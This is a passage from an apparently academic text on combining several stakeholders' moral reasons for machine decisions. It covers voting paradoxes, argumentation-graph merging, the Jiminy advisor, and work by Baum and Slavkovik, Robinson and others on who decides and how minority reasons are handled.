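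A compromise is to vote on one statement at a time and treat earlier results as binding. This always produces consistent judgements, but they depend on the order of the votes.

| The committee votes on | It must then conclude | Majority it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| the reason, then the priority | reporting is due | Olga and Noah |
| the reason, then the verdict | a reason to report doesn't outrank confidentiality | Mina and Noah |
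| the priority, then the verdict | foreseeable harm isn't a reason to report | Mina and Olga |

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose which majority is overruled. Groups often vote in sequence without planning to. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, then has to decide in September on cuts to other spending. A reason theory built over several months has the same weakness, so the group should record the order of its decisions and let members reopen an early one when it forces a conclusion they reject.

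Discussion sometimes removes the problem. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. If their number is odd, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every statement, and that person is consistent, so the majority is too. Mina, Noah and Olga can't line up like this. All three would need to stand at an end, because each is alone on one statement, and a line has only two ends. If Noah came to accept that harm is a reason to report, he would agree with Mina on every statement and the dilemma would disappear.

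The committee could also require more than a simple majority. If it votes on k statements, counting a statement and its denial as one, and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, the accepted statements are guaranteed to be consistent. For three statements, a group of 100 would need 67 votes, but a group of three would need unanimity. Mina, Noah and Olga don't all agree on any of their three statements, so this rule would leave all three undecided.

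### Priorities that go round in a circle

Majorities can contradict each other even if the members accept the same reasons and vote only on how to rank them. Suppose the clinic has one appointment free tonight and three patients want it. Pia is close to a crisis, Quentin has waited longest and Rosa looks after small children. The committee accepts three rules:

- a: NearCrisis(x) → Offer(x)
- b: WaitedLongest(x) → Offer(x)
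- c: SmallChildren(x) → Offer(x)

Mina ranks a above b above c, Noah ranks b above c above a, and Olga ranks c above a above b. Mina and Olga put a above b, Mina and Noah put b above c, and Noah and Olga put c above a. Each of these priorities has a two-to-one majority, and together they form a loop.

All three premises hold, but only one patient can have the appointment. So a defeats b, b defeats c and c defeats a, much as the wait and rescue rules defeated each other at the bridge. The only proper scenario is therefore the empty one, and the combined theory yields no obligation.

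The clinic could therefore leave the appointment empty, although every member's own theory requires it to see someone. The committee would have done better to record no priorities, since on the disjunctive account the clinic would then have to see one of the three patients. The loop would do no harm if the clinic had three free appointments, since offering one to Rosa wouldn't rule out seeing Pia or Quentin.

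Three people can rank three rules in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a loop, or about 6% if every ranking is equally likely. Loops become more common with more rules, but less common if people's rankings are similar. When the majorities differ in size, a group can break a loop by dropping the priority with the narrowest majority. If the votes were 70 to 30, 65 to 35 and 55 to 45, dropping the third priority would overrule 55 people. Mina, Noah and Olga can't do this because their three majorities are the same size.

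The loop and the discursive dilemma are closely related. "a ranks above b", "b ranks above c" and "a ranks above c" can be treated as separate statements, with the third following from the other two. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a similar impossibility for rankings. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), List and Pettit's theorem doesn't overlap with Arrow's, so it was unclear at first how the two problems were connected. According to *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, the later theorem about separately judged statements provides a common structure that also covers Arrow's result. Voting on priorities instead of verdicts therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

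### Merging without a vote

Instead of voting on everything, a group can collect all the rules that anyone proposes and keep only the priorities that everyone shares. The union of the rules includes every member's reasons. No loop can arise from taking the intersection of the priorities, because if everyone ranks a above b and b above c, everyone also ranks a above c, and nobody ranks c above a.

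For the patient whose family has no promise, this method keeps both the report rule and the privacy rule but no priority between them, because Olga disagrees with the other two. The theory therefore has two proper scenarios, and the assistant may either report or not. The method also counts harm to oneself as a reason to report, although Noah denies that it is one. Under a union, one person can add a reason that everyone else considers a prejudice.

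Both steps leave conflicts unsettled. Suppose each of three people brings four rules, all different, and ranks their own. The union has 12 rules, which form 66 pairs. Each person has ranked only 6 pairs, 18 in total, so nobody has ranked the other 48. The rules in some of these pairs will never conflict, but the group will have to decide between those that do.

Larger groups also tend to show fewer shared priorities, even if their members think alike. In the repeated kidney surveys, people departed from their usual answer to controversial choices about 13% of the time. Suppose ten people agree on all 190 pairs among 20 reasons but make independent slips at that rate. All ten would give the same answer for only about 47 pairs. The other 143 or so would look like disagreements, so it is worth repeating the questions before treating a missing priority as a real difference of opinion.

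Accepting any priority that at least one person holds and nobody opposes would fill some of the gaps, but it can bring the loops back. If Mina ranks only a above b, Noah only b above c, and Olga only c above a, nobody opposes anyone else's priority, yet the combined priorities form a loop. This method also counts a blank as consent, when the person may have thought about the conflict and found no winner. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that a group should use the information in withheld judgements. They study a unanimity principle that takes such judgements into account and prove that, for combining people's tastes, it leads in most cases to a rule under which one person decides.

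When people's statements conflict, a group can also look for a weaker statement that none of them has ruled out. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) discusses an example in which one participant prefers to save a group of one adult and four children, while another prefers to save a group of two adults, three children and three dogs. A possible middle ground is that, with no dogs involved, saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. In the paper's models, the first participant's preference implies this statement, and the statement is compatible with what the second participant said.

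The second participant might well accept it if they were swayed by the dogs, but would not if they put adults before children. George and Ozaki require only that each middle-ground statement be compatible with each of a person's statements individually, so a middle ground can still conflict with several of them taken together. They also show that there may be no middle ground, or more than one. Any two that differ in content contradict each other, so the group would again have to choose.

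Pooling decided cases often settles more conflicts than intersecting priorities. Gita and Hugo, the parents who decide whether a child may go out before supper, share no priorities, because Hugo's decision settles only 4 of the 105 possible conflicts between their factors and Gita's settles those 4 the opposite way. An intersection therefore leaves all 105 conflicts open. If the robot childminder pools the two decisions and uses Canavotto's test for inconsistent case bases, 52 conflicts have a definite answer, 4 allow either decision, and 49 have no precedent.

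The drawback is that those 52 answers come from Gita alone. Hugo has neither contradicted nor endorsed them, and a parent who keeps a child in because of school might well reject some. Pooling works best when the people who decide have agreed beforehand to be bound by each other's decisions, as judges do. Otherwise the robot should show Hugo a few of the results before relying on them.

### Objections without replies

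Argument graphs let people disagree about which arguments attack which. Suppose all three committee members now want the assistant to report a third patient. They all recognise the objection that reporting would breach confidentiality, but each answers it differently. Mina replies that a life is at stake, Noah that the patient consented when signing up, and Olga that the patient has already posted the same message in public. None of them accepts the others' replies.

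If the group keeps only the attacks that a majority recognises, the objection stays in the graph with three votes and all the replies drop out with one vote each. The group must then reject reporting, although every member supports it. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, use a similar pattern to prove a general result. They call a set of arguments admissible if its members don't attack one another and the set answers every outside attack on them. They ask which methods keep a set admissible whenever everyone's own graph makes it so. With at least four arguments, only the union of all attacks does this among the methods that:

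- treat people alike and attacks alike
- judge each attack separately
- never drop an attack because it gained support
- keep every attack that all members recognise and add none that nobody recognises.

The union would keep all three replies, and the group would accept reporting. But a union can also produce a conclusion that no member holds. Suppose Mina recognises the confidentiality objection and thinks the patient's consent answers it. Noah sees no breach of confidentiality but thinks the consent was invalid because the patient was in distress. Both support reporting. The union combines Mina's objection with Noah's attack on her reply, so the objection stands unanswered and the group rejects reporting.

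Chen and Endriss prove that, with at least four arguments, any method that treats all attacks alike, judges each attack separately, and respects unanimous views about attacks will sometimes reject an argument that everyone accepts, unless it always copies one person's graph. Majority voting can also turn three graphs without loops into one where A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. Other researchers look for the graph that is closest overall to everyone's graphs. Such methods can guarantee properties that the group wants to keep, but finding the closest graph is computationally hard. If the graphs are small, the group might instead ask Mina and Noah whether they accept each other's objections, which neither had considered when they drew their own graphs.

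### Counting shared reasons

Cariani proposes that supporters of a verdict should count for more when they agree on why it is right. Suppose that on a committee of seven, three members want to report because harm is foreseeable, two want to report because of a promise, and two are opposed. An ordinary vote favours reporting by five to two. Under Cariani's cohesive majority rule, more than half of all members must support the verdict for the same reason. Only three of the seven do, so the group doesn't accept the verdict. A more lenient rule, discounting majority, compares the largest group of supporters who share a reason with the opponents. Reporting then wins by three to two. The group can give foreseeable harm as its reason, provided it also accepts that harm is foreseeable.

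Different reasons don't always weaken a shared verdict. In one of Cariani's examples, two people see someone in the distance and conclude from the person's size and speed that it is a child. One thinks the child is a boy and the other thinks it is a girl, but their agreement doesn't depend on this. In another example, two stockbrokers predict that a client's portfolio will gain 5%. One expects the client's shares in a cookbook company to rise by 10% and those in a shoe company to stay level, while the other expects the reverse. Each broker therefore rejects the predictions behind the other's conclusion.

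Mina and Noah resemble the stockbrokers when they both support reporting but each rejects the other's reason. If they accepted both reasons but stressed different ones, the case for reporting would arguably be stronger than if everyone cited the same fact. Cariani's simplified rules do not capture this difference because they require supporters to share exactly the same reasons. Neither majority version guarantees consistent results. Stricter thresholds do, but they leave more questions open.

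Another approach starts with how each person's reasons produce a preference. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe a person by a set M of reasons that motivate them and a weighing relation ≥ that ranks combinations of reasons. The person finds option x at least as good as option y when

{R in M : R is true of x} ≥ {R in M : R is true of y}.

In their main example, the reasons are that health care is available to everyone (A) and that it is cheap for me (C). The weighing relation ranks the two together highest, followed by A alone, C alone and neither. Someone who considers both reasons prefers expensive care for everyone to cheap care that excludes some people. Someone with the same weighing relation who considers only C prefers the cheap care. They disagree about the policy even though they have the same priorities, so a discussion that gets the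 second person to think about access could end the disagreement, whereas a vote would leave one of them on the losing side.

The formula describes the reasons that motivate people, but Dietrich and List note that it can also describe how normative reasons bear on what people ought to prefer. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), they add that the features that motivate someone can vary with the context of the choice. Two people may therefore disagree only because they were asked in different settings, which is a good reason to show everyone the same cases before comparing their answers.

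Even one person's weighing relation can contain a loop. Dietrich and List imagine a buyer choosing between three cars, each with exactly two of three features: fast, big and environmentally friendly. Depending on which features motivate the buyer, the choices can imply that fast outweighs big, big outweighs environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly outweighs fast. Yet for any fixed set of motivating features, the buyer ranks the cars consistently. The loop can go unnoticed because no available car has only one of the features. Invented options, such as a car that is only fast, would help reveal it.

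Preferences alone may not reveal the reasons behind them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who chooses coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, a model in which the person cares only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. Any attempt to combine reasons across a group faces this uncertainty unless people have said what their reasons are. *Reason-Based Preferences and Preference Aggregation* (Porello, 2019) builds on Dietrich and List's model to set out how the problem of combining preferences based on reasons might look.

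### How people judge the outcomes

Formal conditions such as systematicity don't show which results people would find acceptable. Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked 400 US residents about this in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-Enabled Collective Intelligence*. Each participant read six stories about a committee and saw how its members had voted on the relevant arguments. They then said whether the committee should accept a conclusion, in line with most of the votes, or declare itself undecided and leave the decision to another body. The undecided outcome came from methods that never contradict any member's judgement, much as an intersection keeps only shared priorities.

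Participants chose the majority outcome in 64% of responses. They significantly favoured it in 11 of the 16 versions of the experiment and didn't significantly favour indecision in any. Support was weaker when the votes split six to four than when they split nine to one. It was also weaker when the decision would harm someone, such as a football player facing a ban (59%, compared with 68% otherwise). Reminding participants that all committee members would have to defend the decision, or share the blame if it proved wrong, had no significant effect.

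These results count against merging methods that leave most conflicts unresolved, at least when a large majority agrees and nobody would suffer. They provide less guidance on harder cases, because in every story the majority votes on the arguments all supported the same verdict, so participants never had to choose between a majority's reasons and its verdict. Participants were also judging other people's committees. A closer test would give people the answers of Mina, Olga and Noah, ask which majority should be overruled, and include patients who might send the assistant such a message.

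## Who decides when stakeholders disagree

Mina, Noah and Olga sit on the same committee, so it seems fair to give each of them one vote. The stakeholders in a machine often have less in common. A company builds it, a legislature makes the laws that apply to it, and people live with it in their homes. Someone has to decide which of them get a say, whether their reasons count equally, and what the machine should do if those reasons still conflict.

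### The Jiminy advisor

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a software component that takes norms from several stakeholders and recommends what a machine ought to do. They don't want it to decide by majority or to always put the law, the manufacturer or the user first.

The stakeholders supply their norms in advance because they can't be consulted each time the machine makes a decision. Some norms are reason rules, some define when one thing counts as another, such as a signature as a contract, and some grant permissions, which serve as exceptions. The program applies the norms to the facts to build arguments, which it arranges in a graph.

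In Jiminy's argument graph, an arrow runs from argument A to argument B if A defeats B. A defeats B when A's conclusion conflicts with B's conclusion or an intermediate step in B, and the part of B it conflicts with doesn't have priority over A. A set of arguments is acceptable if it is admissible in Chen and Endriss's sense, with defeats in place of attacks.

Suppose C is the argument that a smart speaker should pass on a recording, B is the argument that it shouldn't because the conversation was private, and A is the argument that the conversation was a radio broadcast and therefore not private. A defeats B, and B defeats C. The largest acceptable set is {A, C}, because A defeats the only argument against C. If two arguments defeat each other, there are two largest acceptable sets, each containing one of them. Liao and colleagues call it a moral dilemma when the obligations in these sets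 conflict.

Their main example is a smart speaker in Norway that records its users and finds evidence of a threat to many lives. The three stakeholders have supplied six norms:

- **The law:** a manufacturer's devices should comply with the law, and a company that does business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
- **The user:** a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and a device that finds a serious threat should report it.
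- **The manufacturer:** a device that finds a serious threat should collect data without permission, and registration in Norway counts as doing business there.

A shared list specifies which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy and complying with the law defeat each other. Collecting data without permission and protecting privacy also defeat each other, as do collecting data without permission and complying with the GDPR. Protecting privacy defeats reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission defeats complying with the law, but not the reverse in either case.

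Jiminy looks for a recommendation at up to four levels.

| Level | What the program combines | Obligations in each acceptable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since each stakeholder's norms stay separate | law: comply with the law; user: protect privacy; manufacturer: collect without permission |
| 2 | the stakeholders' arguments | collect and report, or protect privacy |
| 3 | the norms themselves | comply with the law and the GDPR and report, or collect and report, or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
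| 4 | the norms and a ranking of stakeholders | comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

At the third level, the program can build an argument that needs norms from two stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires the company to comply with the GDPR. In this case the new argument makes matters worse by adding a third option to the existing two.

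At the fourth level, Jiminy applies its own rules for ranking stakeholders. If the device collects data, the law ranks above the manufacturer. The law also ranks above the user if there is a threat, but below the user otherwise. Only one acceptable set remains, so the speaker reports the threat.

Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the ranking rules, and they leave open who should write them. Whoever writes the rules can change the outcome. If they ranked the user above the law even during a threat, the speaker would protect privacy and report nothing. However, the system prevents a stakeholder from using a ranking that favours it to win the argument over whether that ranking's conditions hold.

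Some less obvious choices also affect the result. If complying with the law and collecting without permission defeated each other, the second level would have a third option, to comply with the law and report the threat. Permissions have an even greater effect because they always take priority over obligations. When Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy, the third level already settles the matter in favour of reporting. The law may be a suitable source for such an exception, but the definitions also allow the manufacturer to write one for itself.

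The result also depends on the standard for accepting arguments. Liao and colleagues use the largest acceptable sets, but they also discuss a more cautious standard, which starts from undefeated arguments and adds only what those arguments defend. At the second level, this standard accepts no obligations. Jiminy would then detect no dilemma, and if it stopped there it would recommend nothing, much as the contradictory priorities at the bridge left the agent free to do anything.

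An earlier version of the paper, by Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2022), also uses a ranking of moral values. It suggests that certification authorities could supply the ranking when they approve a system for sale, and that users could set their own order for systems that can't do much harm. This division is sensible for a smart home, but it still leaves the authorities to decide which values matter most.

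### Moving the moral question

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that replacing a ranking of stakeholders with a procedure that treats everyone's views alike only moves the moral judgement somewhere else. Kevin Baum also worked on the bridge agent, and Marija Slavkovik on Jiminy.

A machine's moral decision-making can be divided into three stages. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the relevant factors and determines how they bear on each option. In moral assessment, it classifies the options as permissible, forbidden or required. In moral decision, it chooses one of the permissible options and carries it out.

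They also distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation, which belongs mainly to evaluation, combines factors such as privacy and truth, or the interests of different people, into a judgement about an option. Uncertainty aggregation combines judgements across the situations the machine might be in and the moral views that might be correct, and may be necessary at any stage. Social aggregation combines the judgements or preferences of several people. It often happens at the decision stage, when stakeholders favour different permissible options, but designers can also use it earlier to replace a moral evaluation they can't agree on.

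Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a platform that has to decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child taken during the Vietnam War. The child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive. They mark three factors as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral for each option.

| Option | Photo of a naked child | Photo in the public domain | Historical document |
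|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

Counting the factors in favour of each option gives one for removing the post and two for leaving it up. Another rule looks only at the most decisive factor for each option. Baum and Slavkovik take this to be the photograph's history for removal and the child's nakedness for leaving the post up. Each factor counts against its option, so the options tie. The rule would favour removal if the child's nakedness were decisive for both options, and leaving the post up if the history were.

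Assessing the options also requires choosing a rule. A rule that requires at least two favourable factors permits only leaving the post up, while a rule that rejects any option with an unfavourable factor permits neither option.

It would be natural to ask the public instead. The case against relying on this to avoid moral commitments has six steps:

1. A machine needs some way to combine the considerations that bear on its options.
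2. No moral theory has enough support to settle how it should do so.
3. Designers may therefore have the machine follow some combination of people's views.
4. To do this, they have to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh each person's input, and which procedure to use.
5. These decisions affect what the machine does, and they aren't morally neutral.
6. So combining people's views moves the moral commitments into the design of the procedure but doesn't remove them.

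The photograph shows why the fourth and fifth steps are hard to deny. Before the platform holds a vote, someone has to make a judgement about privacy and dignity to decide how much Kim Phúc's view should count. They could give her a veto or count her as one user among millions, in which case her view would make almost no difference.

But the argument doesn't show that the new question is as hard as the old one. Users who disagree about the photograph might easily agree that the person in it should have a veto, and then moving the question would be progress. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation either. They mainly worry that it can hide moral choices inside a trained model or an ill-defined procedure, where nobody can challenge them.

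Vincent Conitzer and colleagues seem to take the opposite view in a 2024 position paper. They argue that social choice theory, the study of methods for turning individual judgements into collective ones, should guide AI developers in dealing with diverse human feedback. According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer and colleagues emphasise that near-copies of an option shouldn't affect the outcome, that people shouldn't gain by misreporting their views, and that it shouldn't matter who holds which view.

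These properties are themselves moral and practical standards, so adopting them is compatible with the relocation argument. Social choice theory also helps make the relocated commitments explicit by showing which standards a method meets and which standards no method can meet together. The two positions would conflict only if someone claimed that the theory could be used to choose among the standards without a moral judgement.

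Baum and Slavkovik's more specific objection to the third property is that identity sometimes matters, as when people let whoever has a birthday order lunch first. They also draw on the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which leaves some matters to particular individuals. For example, a majority of other users shouldn't be able to overrule someone who wants their own phone to block nude images. Sen proved that this condition can't always hold alongside other attractive ones, so designers have to decide which matters to leave to individuals.

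### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three of the design choices in the relocation argument. Standing concerns whose views count, measurement concerns how to find out those views, and aggregation concerns how to combine them. For the therapy assistant, the clinic would have to decide whether to include patients or only staff, whether to interview people or infer their views from past choices, and whether to vote on reasons or on verdicts. It can't leave these decisions to the group's collective view, because the group has no collective view until somebody has made them.

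Each choice also gives people a chance to influence the result. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a way the actor prefers.

| Choice | What designers could do | What participants or outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | admit only groups likely to agree with them | frighten opponents into staying away, or kill them |
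| Measurement | ask loaded questions or leave out options | spread disinformation or misreport their own views |
| Aggregation | give extra weight to favourable groups, as in gerrymandering | hack the program that combines the views |

Designers can favor the result they want without using an obviously unfair method. They can compare several defensible methods, choose the one most likely to give that result, and then defend it on principle. A clinic could make this harder by publishing its method before collecting any answers and reporting afterwards what the verdict would have been under the main alternatives.

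Under Seth Baum's definition, teaching ethics also counts as manipulation, because it changes people's values. A designer therefore needs a standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and the group's combined values can't fully provide one. For example, if all living adults have standing, someone who kills their opponents hasn't broken the rule about standing, because the dead no longer have any. The killing is still wrong, but we need a law or moral principle from outside the procedure to judge it wrong. This need for an outside standard strongly supports the relocation argument.

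How easily people can manipulate a reason theory depends on its structure. Where numerical weights add up, someone could gain influence by submitting the same consideration in ten different wordings. This wouldn't work in a default theory with a fixed order, where ten low-ranking rules are no stronger than one. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre note that in Jiminy, a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. Asking all stakeholders to submit their norms at the same time would solve that problem but would also stop them from learning from one another.

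### Truth, compromise and fair claims

How good a procedure is also depends on what it is for. When two friends disagree about whether the cinema is open, their opinions are evidence about a fact, but if one wants to go skiing and the other snorkelling, there is no fact to discover and they need a compromise. It is less clear what moral disagreement calls for. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) sorts the proposals for handling it in AI systems into three families.

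| Family | How it uses people's views | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Moral solutions | largely sets aside the details of the disagreement | apply the theory one thinks true; find principles people agree on; find principles they would agree on under ideal conditions |
| Compromise solutions | as input to a fair outcome | vote or use another social choice method; pursue several moral goals at once |
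| Epistemic solutions | as evidence of what is right | act under moral uncertainty; seek reflective equilibrium |

In one of Robinson's examples, Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. Both would like to go on holiday, but only if it is permissible. Splitting the money might be a fair compromise between two preferences, but Emma and Fred want to know what they ought to do.

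The most popular rule for moral uncertainty is to maximise expected moral value. Baum and Slavkovik write the general form for an option a as

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c),

where c is a possible situation, v is a moral view and Pr is the probability of the two together. Suppose there is an even chance that Emma is right. If the duty exists, keeping the money has a moral value of −100. If it doesn't, giving the money away has a value of −10. The other two outcomes have a value of 0. Keeping the money then has an expected value of −50 and giving it away −5, so the rule favours the donation.

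These probabilities may need to change with the circumstances. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. Saving the insulin does more good if the blockade lasts, but the robot can't reliably predict whether it will. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of the utilitarian judgement about the insulin but not about the patient.

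Adjusting the theories' weights separately for each act can lead the robot to choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose utilitarian and duty-based theories start with equal weight. Saving the insulin scores 10 and saving the patient 9 under the utilitarian theory, and 2 and 1 under the duty-based theory, so both rank the insulin higher. If the robot's uncertainty cuts the utilitarian weight for the insulin to a tenth of its original value, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the insulin scores about 2.7 and the patient 5, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They see it as a limitation of methods that ignore context. One could equally take it as a warning against adjusting weights separately for each act, since the robot would have to explain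 why it rejected an option that both theories ranked higher.

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest family, because applying a theory that many people reject is risky and agreed principles rarely cover every dispute. Choosing between compromise and epistemic solutions is harder. People may accept either, and neither guarantees a morally right answer. Robinson therefore proposes choosing the method with the least moral risk. That risk depends on how likely the method is to go wrong and how bad the mistakes would be.

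The quality of information about people's views can matter more than the family of methods used. Robinson suggests that inferring people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and then combining those views may be much riskier than looking for a coherent position among the views of moral philosophers. With better information, combining people's views could become the less risky option.

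Estimating moral risk requires a view about which mistakes are worst, so the relocation argument still applies to this proposal. Robinson accepts that some contentious design choices are unavoidable. The proposal is most useful when people who disagree about the right act can agree about the worst error. For example, Mina and Olga might both think an avoidable death is worse than an unnecessary phone call, even though they rank confidentiality differently. They could then agree that a staff member should check on the patient before anyone contacts the family.

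Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) describe AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims. According to Baum and Slavkovik, they want a machine's principles to come from fair deliberation in which people take part. Their approach combines elements of two of Robinson's families, because people look for terms they can accept and the machine then applies the resulting principles.

Treating people's views as claims also suggests that others should answer an objection even if only one person makes it, whereas a losing vote needs no answer once it has been counted. If Olga objects that a patient's confidentiality deserves protection, the others should explain why the danger outweighs it, or change the rule. Somebody still has to make moral judgments about who may make a claim and what counts as fair treatment, but people can now dispute those judgments openly.

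### What happens to a minority's reasons

Even a fair process can leave someone on the losing side. The group can delete the minority's reason from its theory, rank it below other reasons, record it as a dissent, or turn it into an exception.

On the clinic's committee, only Noah thinks that a promise to a patient's family is a reason to contact them. Suppose a patient has a panic attack. This is a crisis, but it isn't dangerous, so the only relevant rules are:

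- the promise rule, FamilyPromised(x) → Tell(x)
- the confidentiality rule, Sensitive(x) → ¬Tell(x)

| Treatment of Noah's reason | Patient never agreed to the promise | Patient agreed to the promise | Patient never agreed but has made the crisis public |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete it | don't tell | don't tell | no duty either way |
| rank it below confidentiality | don't tell | don't tell | tell |
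| record it as a dissent | don't tell | don't tell | no duty either way |
| keep it only where the patient agreed, above confidentiality | don't tell | tell | no duty either way |

In the third column, the information is no longer sensitive, so the confidentiality rule doesn't apply. Recording a dissent produces the same verdicts as deletion, but anyone who reviews the theory later can see what Noah thought and why. Mina gave the promise no weight because the patient had never agreed to it, so the exception might satisfy her as well as Noah.

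A single expert advisor tends to leave out minority reasons without noticing, because a theory built from one person's objections contains only the reasons that person gives. The expert can write exceptions quickly, since nobody else has to agree to the wording. Relying on one expert may be acceptable for technical questions about risk. But being the best at predicting danger doesn't give a psychiatrist the authority to decide what patients may keep private.

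When stakeholders vote, the outcome depends on what they vote on. Voting on verdicts leaves everyone's reasons unrecorded, and voting on reasons removes any reason that lacks a majority. Voting on priorities keeps the minority's reason but ranks it lower, so that reason can still settle cases where the stronger one is absent. This is better for people in Noah's position, provided the theory already includes their reason.

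A committee can use all four treatments. It can publish dissenting opinions alongside its decision, as appeal courts often do. For this to be more than a courtesy to the dissenters, someone must have the right to reopen the question when a new case supports the dissent.

A deliberating group has the best chance of finding an exception, because its members can ask one another why they object. Robinson expects deliberation to leave people better informed and sometimes to produce a consensus, so the group still needs another method for resolving the disagreements that remain. Pressure can also silence people, as it did the students who stopped giving their reasons when challenged. Collecting everyone's reasons in writing before the discussion would help protect people who are outnumbered.

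Jiminy's fourth level ranks a losing argument lower but keeps it in the graph. The smart speaker can therefore tell the user that the argument for privacy lost to the argument for complying with the law, because the law ranks higher during a threat. The user can then dispute the ranking or deny that there was a threat. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise suggests that argumentation may make a machine's decisions easier to explain.

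Some minority reasons don't belong in the theory. Suppose one member of a hospital committee thinks that patients with a criminal record matter less. Even if the committee ranked it last, this reason would still decide who gets a kidney whenever the other reasons didn't settle the matter. The committee should delete the reason and record why, since a majority can also be wrong about which reasons are prejudices.
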